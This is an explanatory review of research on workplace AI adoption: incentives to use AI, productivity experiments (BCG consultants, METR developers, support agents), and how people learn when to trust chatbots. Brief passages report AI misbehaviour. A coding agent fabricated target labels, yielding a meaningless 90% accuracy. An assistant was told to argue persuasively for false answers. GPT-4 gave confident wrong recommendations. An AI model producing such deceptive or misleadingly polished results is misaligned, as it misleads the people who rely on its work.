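An employer that wants its staff to use AI will find it much easier to count how often they use it than to measure what they achieve with it. Steven Kerr described the general problem of rewarding one thing while hoping for another in 1975, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled it in 1991. In their model, an employee divides their effort between work the employer can measure and work it can't, and a stronger reward for the measured work draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better with a weak reward or none.

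Suppose an employee uses a chatbot only when it saves time. Their employer then starts counting AI use in performance reviews, and each logged use is worth five minutes of effort to the employee. They will now also use the chatbot on tasks where it wastes up to five minutes. They were already using it on tasks where it saved time, so the reward adds use only on tasks they expected to take longer with it. Counting tokens is an even cruder measure, because a longer prompt or a needless second attempt raises the total without changing the work delivered.

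Measuring output doesn't fully solve the problem. Cho and colleagues observe that an organisation will record large gains from AI if it measures things AI produces easily, such as documents. Those gains are real only if somebody needed the documents. They also argue that AI use is the dominant strategy for individuals, because it gives them competitive results sooner. If an employer grades staff against one another, someone who doubts the tool's value may use it anyway to avoid falling behind.

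The argument against usage rewards depends on employees already knowing which uses are worthwhile. If they have never tried the chatbot on half their tasks, a reward may lead them to discover that it saves an hour on some of them, which would make up for many wasted five-minute attempts. This favours a temporary reward for trying new uses over a permanent one for volume. Company records on usage quotas and token leaderboards are more direct evidence of how staff respond.

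### The case for wide and early use

If nobody can predict which uses of AI will save money, trying many and keeping the few that do may be the cheapest way to find out. Suppose each trial costs $100 of staff time, and one in ten uncovers a use that saves $20 a week for two years. Each success saves $2,080, so the average trial returns $208. An auditor who examined the trials individually would still find that nine in ten had lost money.

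The return on experimenting with AI is higher if colleagues can copy a successful use. If ten people each save $20 a week, the discovery is worth $20,800 over two years, but the employee who made it receives only a small part of that. Without encouragement, staff will therefore experiment less than is good for the organisation. This gives employers a reasonable case for a usage mandate, a rule that staff must use AI. The argument holds only if people notice when a trial has failed, stop, and tell others what they learned. A mandate that measures only how much staff use AI gives them no reason to do so.

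Early losses can also be an investment in reorganisation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a broadly useful technology spends time on training and redesigning its work. Its accounts record that time as a cost but don't record the know-how gained as an asset, so measured productivity dips. Productivity later appears to rise by more than the technology alone would explain, because the know-how is producing output but the accounts still omit it as an input.

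Suppose a firm with 100 staff makes 100 units a year. If ten of the staff spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output falls to 90 and productivity appears to drop by 10%. If the new process then yields 105 units a year, the firm makes up the loss in the following two years. The first year's figures would look the same if those ten people had achieved nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues made an earlier form of this argument in 2017, when they attributed the lack of visible gains from AI to an "implementation lag".

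Cho and colleagues give reasons why the lag may vary between firms. Some employees learn to use AI much faster than others, and a hierarchy that separates AI specialists from the people who do the work can waste the specialists' expertise. Their model scores a firm's hierarchy and its incentives between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two scores, so a firm that scores 0.7 on both gets 49% of the benefit of its AI expertise. They don't estimate the scores for any real firm, but the multiplication implies that improving one score helps more when the other is already high. A firm that has improved only its training, for example, may see little return for a while.

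Organisations can use the J-curve to excuse any loss if nobody says when the upturn should come. Some of the know-how may also lose its value when a new model arrives, since workarounds for an old model's weaknesses are useless once those weaknesses are gone. The case for treating early losses as an investment is therefore stronger when they produce a better-organised workflow than when they produce skill with a particular chatbot.

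Habit and fear can keep use too low in the meantime. An employee who discovers that a chatbot can do half their job has good reason to hide it if they expect the firm to cut staff in response. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who underestimate the AI also use it too little. They do more by hand, which avoids losses but also misses gains.

Firms may also hold back because they fear a rare disaster. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. By the end, 84% of firms used AI when they could insure against its failures, compared with 75% when they couldn't. With insurance available, the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33, and the firms' total capital was higher. Three pairs of simulated runs can't show how many real firms are too cautious,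 but they illustrate how a firm could sensibly refuse a tool that pays on average if one bad failure might ruin it.

### Telling waste from investment

Losses in the first few months could mean either that people are still learning to use a chatbot or that the use is simply waste. If they are learning, people with a year's experience should do better than newcomers of similar ability on the same task with the same model. We would also expect staff to drop the uses that fail and colleagues to copy the ones that work. If the use is waste, long experience will make little difference and the failed uses will continue. Researchers need to compare experienced users and newcomers at the same time so that they don't mistake a model upgrade for learning.

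Another test would be for an employer to drop its AI usage target for a randomly chosen half of its teams. Staff in those teams should keep the uses they have found worthwhile. If their use falls sharply and the quantity and quality of their work stay the same, the target was producing waste. If their work gets worse, the target was encouraging valuable uses that staff had too little reason to take up themselves.

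Testing the models about replacing workers requires different data. So-so automation should reduce headcount while barely changing the full cost of serving a customer, including the customer's own time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would test for the layoff trap by looking for profits that fall as firms lay off large numbers of staff, especially in industries with many competitors, whereas ordinary cost-cutting technology should raise profits.

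The most useful step for a firm that defends its early losses as investment is to write down the size and date of the expected return before it starts. The firm that gave up 10 units in its first year would have made 300 units over three years without AI, so it should have made at least that many by the end of the third year. If it has made only 285, the investment has not yet paid off, even if productivity has risen since the first year.

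## Experiments on professional work: where AI helped and where it hurt

Gans's model predicts that a worker will gain from a chatbot on some tasks, lose on others and struggle to tell which are which. Experiments can test this by giving AI to randomly chosen workers and comparing their results with those of the others. The experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. It used GPT-4, then the most capable model available but now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to current AI. They are still good evidence of what skilled people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

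### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 758 consultants. Each did a baseline task without AI and then a similar task under a randomly assigned condition. A third worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. They had reason to try hard, because supervisors heard about the top 20% and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that affects bonuses.

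About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work.

For the other half, the researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions. They started from the business cases BCG uses in job interviews and revised the task over several rounds of testing. The consultants received a spreadsheet of a company's figures, along with notes from interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed how to read it. Even with all the material, GPT-4 tended to reach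 the wrong conclusion.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand task: share with the right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

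On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster, averaged over the two AI groups. Quality rose by about 32%. Consultants who had done poorly on the baseline task gained most, but stronger ones also gained. When shoe-design specialists regraded all the answers, they found slightly larger improvements. The gain was smaller, at 12% to 14%, when designers scored only the creativity of each shoe idea, so GPT-4 may have improved the finished answers more than the ideas in them.

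On the brand task, 84% of consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with about 65% of those using GPT-4, a difference of 19 percentage points. (The paper's abstract describes GPT-4 users as 19% less likely to be correct, but the relative fall was about 23%.) The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and judging by the control group, most of them could have solved the problem alone. GPT-4 users who were given prompting guidance did worse than those who weren't. That difference could be due to chance, but it may also mean that training people to use a chatbot makes them trust it more when it is wrong.

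A manager reading these recommendations would have had trouble spotting the bad ones. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations, even the wrong ones, as clearer and more persuasive.

The time saved on the brand task came nowhere near making up for the errors. Consultants with GPT-4 alone saved about 7 minutes each and made about 14 extra errors per hundred. By Lijo's break-even defect cost, using it was worthwhile only if a wrong recommendation took less than 49 minutes to deal with, or 47 minutes for consultants who also had the guidance. A real company that backed the wrong brand would lose far more than that.

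The experiment shows how far capable people will follow a bad answer when one is available, though about two-thirds of those with AI still got the problem right. It doesn't show how often consultants meet problems like this, because the researchers designed the task so that the model would get it wrong and tested no others like it.

Later models have moved the boundary a long way. In the GDPval comparisons described earlier, GPT-5 beat professionals about three times as often as GPT-4o did, and today's models are stronger than both. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that a new model may bring any given task within reach. They don't report testing a newer model on the brand task, but it would be surprising if the best ones still failed at a problem that depends on reading a spreadsheet alongside some interview notes. Employers therefore shouldn't use the experiment to decide which tasks to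 keep away from AI.

Some tasks are still beyond AI's abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Experienced programmers

METR's trial in early 2025 came closer to ordinary work, because the participants brought their own tasks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or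 none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. Before the draw, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The developers were not bad at judging their work in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the real times at about 0.6. It was the effect of AI that they got wrong. (People misjudge the time AI saves on much simpler tasks too.)

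Developers in this trial could choose whether to use AI, which is its most important detail for the question of overuse. A developer who cared only about speed, and knew how the tool affected it, would have left it off whenever it slowed them down, and so lost no time on average. In the screen recordings, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown, which makes the trial unusually direct evidence of overuse.

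There are two other possible explanations. Several developers said that being in an experiment led them to use AI more than was productive, although the slowdown didn't clearly depend on whether they described their use as normal. Some also found working with AI less tiring, and a person might reasonably accept slower work if it is easier, though their employer might not.

The rest of the explanation is the kind of work the developers were doing. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they kept. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand.

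The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers already knew how to do. AI could be a great help on unfamiliar ones, and one developer using a feature of the software for the first time thought it had saved three hours. These comparisons rest on small groups of tasks, but they suggest that it made sense to reserve early-2025 tools for unfamiliar work.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

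The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, which was easier to do because METR (2026) had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most.

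This argument assumes that developers can tell where AI will help, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. Some evidence suggests they can at least rank their tasks by how much AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second dataset, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. If the tasks they held back followed the same pattern, leaving them out lowered the estimate. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

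METR has since tried other methods, most of which give much larger estimates. In one, METR (2026) took 5,305 records of seven staff members working with a coding agent in January and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These estimates cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, some of which they might never have done by hand. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but thought the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

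METR's latest experiment, the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result can help an employer decide whether to pay for an upgrade, but it can't reveal overuse because no participants worked without AI.

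METR has also studied a whole organisation, though without an experiment. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, we would expect AI to help more at a company that builds it than at most other organisations.

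### Experiments with clear gains

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), the customer-support study mentioned earlier, is one of the best-known results in AI's favour. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. New and less skilled agents became faster and better, whereas the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

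The study used a staggered rollout rather than a randomised trial, but it measured real work over many months, which few experiments do. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose chatbots because the developer had built the assistant for this one job, using past support conversations, and the same kinds of question came up repeatedly.

In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks suited to their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

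Programmers have also done well with AI in other experiments. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster, though a model's training data will have included a great deal of similar code. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found a 26% increase in completed tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Becker and colleagues object that such counts can rise without more work getting done, because developers may split one change into several. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly assigning them.

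*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some field experiments with programmers found a significant increase in the number of code changes accepted, while others found no significant change. Results differ partly because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of programmers' productivity and related outcomes in the literature, of which a typical study uses five. They conclude that coding assistants can raise productivity, but that no simple answer holds across settings.

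A wider review, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), puts the typical gain at 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The lower field results suggest that AI may help less on work that is ambiguous or depends on other people's work. If so, the average published gain overstates what most offices should expect from the same model.

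Beginners also do not always gain the most from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe an experiment with law exams in which AI greatly helped the weakest students and made the strongest ones do worse. But among small-business owners in Kenya, strong performers benefited from an AI adviser, while weak ones tended to do worse when they followed its suggestions. A likely reason is that a support agent needs the right reply to a question the company has answered before, whereas a business owner has to judge whether a plausible suggestion suits their business. Owners who are already good at this can pick out the useful advice.

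### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They ask whether a person with AI does better than the person alone (augmentation), and whether the person and AI together do better than either one alone (synergy).

Since the papers measure everything from exam marks to minutes, the researchers convert each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

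g = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

A small correction then removes a bias that arises when groups are small. The sign is reversed for measures such as time, where lower is better. Suppose people working alone average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A g of 0.53 means that people with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

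Vaccaro and colleagues found an effect size (g) of 0.53 for augmentation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. g depends on how much people's scores vary as well as on how much AI helps. The BCG consultants' quality scores rose by only 1.3 points out of 10 with GPT-4 alone, but the scores varied so little that this gives a g of about 2.4.

The 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone gave a g of −0.35 for synergy, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. On average, then, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis found similar effects, with a g of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy, even though most of its 370 results involved older kinds of AI.

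The negative figure can indicate underuse as easily as overuse. The table shows two hypothetical cases with the same shortfall that need opposite remedies.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change from person alone | Shortfall against the better of the two | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 80 | 60 | 72 | −8 | 8 | The person |
| Sorting insurance claims | 60 | 80 | 72 | +12 | 8 | The AI |

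The person working on the contract does worse with the AI than they would have done alone, as the consultants did on the brand task. On the claims, the person overrules an AI that is usually right, and the organisation would do better to leave the task to the AI. Overruling it is a form of underuse, and the organisation also pays for the person's time.

The pooled figure mixes both cases, but other results suggest that the second is common. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people gained a lot from AI only when it was better than they were. The AI alone clearly beat people alone at making decisions, but the two were about equal at creating things. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as leads for future experiments, because the studies differ in many ways at once.

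The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because the benchmark is whichever score is higher, the person's or the AI's. Even if the two are equally good, one will score higher by luck. With 50 scores in each group, this alone would produce an apparent shortfall of about 0.08. That is too small to explain the whole −0.35, but leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall further, to 0.20.

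More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average g of 0.53 is a poor prediction for any particular job. Smaller studies reported larger gains from augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading for the meta-analysis, and humans checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system rechecked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

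The meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which leaves out METR's February update and makes the evidence old. BCG's consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, but the journal article did not appear until March 2026. Many of the other experiments must also have tested models much weaker than today's. If AI alone has improved faster than people's skill at working with it, the shortfall is now larger, and more of it comes from people interfering with good answers.

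Leaving a task to AI is still riskier than these scores suggest, because they don't show the rare, expensive mistakes a person would have caught.

### From an experiment to an organisation

An experiment can measure the effect of AI on the tasks its designers chose, but an organisation needs to know how much of its own work resembles the shoe project and how much resembles the brand problem. Even a small share of tasks like the brand problem can cancel out the gains on the rest. If a chatbot saves 10 minutes on each suitable task and loses 190 on each unsuitable one, it saves no time overall when 5% of tasks are unsuitable. A manager can't tell from the BCG results whether the share in their department is 1% or 20%.

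Participants also don't choose whether to have the tool, as people in an ordinary office often do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that early adopters are more often men and more confident with technology. If the people who take up a chatbot are also those who gain most from it, a voluntary rollout will show larger gains than an experiment, and requiring everyone else to use the tool will bring smaller gains than the early users saw.

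Most experiments end when the participant hands in the work. They don't track how much of it colleagues then have to correct, or whether anyone uses the time saved for something valuable. METR's first trial went further than most by counting the time developers spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their code. Faster work on single tasks also may not lead to more finished products. Developers with AI write much more code but don't release as much new software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

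BCG judges its consultants on quality within an agreed deadline, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that AI's effects could be quite different where employers reward speed, as many call centres do. A consultant who can lose a bonus over a bad answer has much more reason to check what the chatbot says than someone with a target for calls per hour.

Experiments can also make AI look less useful than it will become. Participants usually have a few hours with the tool, while an organisation has years to learn where it works and rearrange jobs around it. METR found no clear improvement over its developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so practice alone may not be enough. But no experiment of this kind let a firm divide the work differently between its staff and the AI, the arrangement that did best in the pooled results.

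## Experiments on how people decide when to use a chatbot

Employees who choose when to use a chatbot have to guess how long a task would take with and without it, and whether the chatbot would get it right. Like METR's developers, people misjudge the time, even on tasks that take a minute. They also generalise too much from the few answers they have seen a chatbot give.

### Using AI for simple tasks

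For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. They wrote 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes by hand, with an easy and a harder version of each of 12 kinds. The easy arithmetic task was to add 27 and 56, and the harder one was to add seven numbers. Other tasks were to give a synonym, write a one-sentence summary or write a product review.

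In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could use a GPT-4o chatbot below the answer box. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with the chatbot, and timed them. They also asked 600 people how they would prefer to do the tasks, and how much time and effort each way would take.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI, given the choice | 33% | 47% |
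| Easy tasks only | 20% | 38% |
| Harder tasks only | 46% | 57% |
| Seconds per task, alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds per task, with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Seconds saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |
| Mental effort alone, from 1 to 7 | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Mental effort with AI, from 1 to 7 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People predicted their unaided times well, but using the chatbot took twice as long as they expected. They thought it would save almost a minute, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easy tasks, the chatbot increased their time from 60.2 to 70.2 seconds.

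Participants spent 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds on dealing with the reply. Those two figures account for the whole time, so one of them must include the wait for the reply. Prompting took this long even though 41% of prompts were copies of the instructions.

Because of this overhead, the chatbot helped most with tasks that required a lot of writing. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds on rewriting a rambling paragraph, but added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make. The averages imply that it saved roughly 25 seconds on the harder tasks. A newer model would probably help little with the easy tasks, since the researchers had to discard only 2.3% of the AI-assisted answers as wrong or poor. An assistant that already has the document open would help more, because nobody would have to paste anything.

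Whether this counts as overuse depends on how much saving effort matters. Yu and colleagues describe much of the AI use as saving neither time nor effort. But the second study provides the best evidence, because the researchers chose who used AI, and there the chatbot made the work feel easier on 17 of the 24 tasks. In the other two studies, people who chose AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they may have turned to it when they were finding a task hard.

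It is harder to explain why people used the chatbot so much more than the predictions implied. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did. That figure includes anyone who typed at least one prompt, even to check an answer or out of curiosity, so it overstates how much people relied on the chatbot. One participant explained, "I used AI because it was there." Office workers could easily do the same if their employer has put an assistant in their email and word processor.

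Using AI also made people more likely to use it again. In the third study, 592 people began by doing two tasks by hand, doing two tasks with AI, or filling in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks any way they liked. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. The questionnaire group behaved much like those who had started by hand, so the difference came from using the chatbot. Those who had used it were also less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster.

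This is not very surprising, because the participants had done both tasks with AI and had no unaided times for comparison. They may also have kept using the chatbot simply because they were already using it. The final tasks came straight after the first ones, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day.

Yu and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and none of them had a manager, a deadline or a colleague waiting for the work. An office worker might choose more carefully because mistakes would matter, or less carefully if the employer counts AI use. The time lost is also small. An employee who used a chatbot for thirty easy tasks a day and lost ten seconds on each would waste five minutes. Overuse causes larger losses when people misjudge whether the chatbot's answer will be right.

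### Judging a chatbot by a few answers

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people see it do one thing and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

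For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model could predict the changes fairly well from the text of the questions. People were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how a stronger model can produce worse results. Two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, and its user realises this. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which most people learn first. Its user sees it succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus and assumes it can do single-variable calculus too.

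Suppose each user has ten questions of each type. The first user asks the weaker model ten questions and gets ten right answers. The second asks the stronger model thirty and gets twenty right and ten wrong. If a right answer is worth $1, the second user is worse off only if each wrong answer costs more than $1.

To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers:

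score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. With α at 1, a person should use the model whenever b is at least 50%. With α at 99, they should use it only when b is at least 99%. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when α was 1, at 0.569, and lowest when α was 99, at 0.379.

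The second result is weaker than it looks. The best model in the high-stakes case scored barely higher, at 0.392, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical estimate of people's beliefs. The models are also long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because a model that succeeds more often gives people more reason to trust it on tasks where it still fails. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that benchmark results can have the same effect on managers, who may assume that the gains extend to untested tasks.

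Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, later studied why people misjudge what AI can do. They found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard. They used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people found them. Participants still predicted that it would do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more faith in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

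This can also lead people to use a chatbot too little. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. They showed parents real answers that were all equally useless. Some were reasonable mistakes that stayed close to the question, such as advice on where to fit a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others were bizarre. When offered a link to the chatbot or one to ordinary articles, 39% of the parents who saw the bizarre mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones.

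Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find the same effect on use. They showed 577 people a tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 23 cents among people who had seen it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may react less to surprising errors when money is at stake, or when the pattern of errors is easy to see.

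More errors lowered bids only a little, from 27 cents after one error in ten examples to 21 cents after five. Someone who treated those error rates as exact would have cut their bid by 20 cents. Ten examples are too few to justify a cut that large, but the small response fits other evidence that people adjust slowly.

People also carry their opinion of a chatbot from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. When participants' estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This was misleading because the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately, but some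 carry-over is sensible in general, since a system that does one job well is often good at others.

### Confidence in an agent's work

These studies used short questions or simple diagrams, whereas many people now give whole projects to agents. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent for 30 minutes. They had to build a model that predicted which employees would leave, from data that didn't record who had left. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent that information from certain columns and then "predict" it from the same columns, so the model's apparent accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 built one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed.

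Before starting, participants rated how much they trusted AI and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who gave higher ratings tended to be more confident in their output afterwards (the correlation was 0.68, where 1 is perfect). Graders did not find their work significantly more valid or complete, so a manager who judged quality by their confidence could easily have been misled.

The researchers present their findings as hypotheses, and they could assess validity for only 17 people. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance, so comfort with delegating may still be related to how good the work is.

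People's accounts of how closely they supervise AI were also unreliable. Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven were less involved in the work than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may explain part of this. But an employer who asks staff whether they keep control of AI output could get sincere but wrong answers. Participants who stayed involved understood their work better but finished less of it, so people may hand over too much when deadlines are tight.

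### Whether experience corrects these mistakes

The best evidence that people can learn when to trust an AI comes from experiments in which they find out when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science and logic questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong in the early rounds. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted advice from the reliable assistant 67% of the time and from the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they accepted the reliable assistant's advice 38% of the time and the unreliable one's 48% of the time, so they had not learned to favour the reliable assistant.

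The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, even when arguing for a false answer, so this was a harsher test than most office use. In the first of the four experiments, participants got feedback showing that the assistant had answered four questions in a row wrong, yet they still followed it 61% of the time on a fifth that they were unsure about.

Learning can be slow even when the feedback is good. Biswas and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every trial, but participants changed their estimates at about half the rate that would be correct under probability theory. In one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% right on both types of problem, while humans got 78% on the easy type and 23% on the hard one, so it was best to use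 the AI only for the hard problems. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both types.

Some of the people who chose the AI for everything may have been unlucky, because a few dozen tries are too few to tell 66% from 78% reliably. But when the researchers removed the AI's name and other human touches, only 15% chose it for everything. A chatbot's friendly manner may therefore make it harder for people to learn its weaknesses.

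Evidence from longer use is more encouraging. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who used an agent to coordinate with others by email became much more comfortable letting it handle first contact, but no more comfortable letting it handle clarifications. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks unusual, although The Decoder describes that increase as small.

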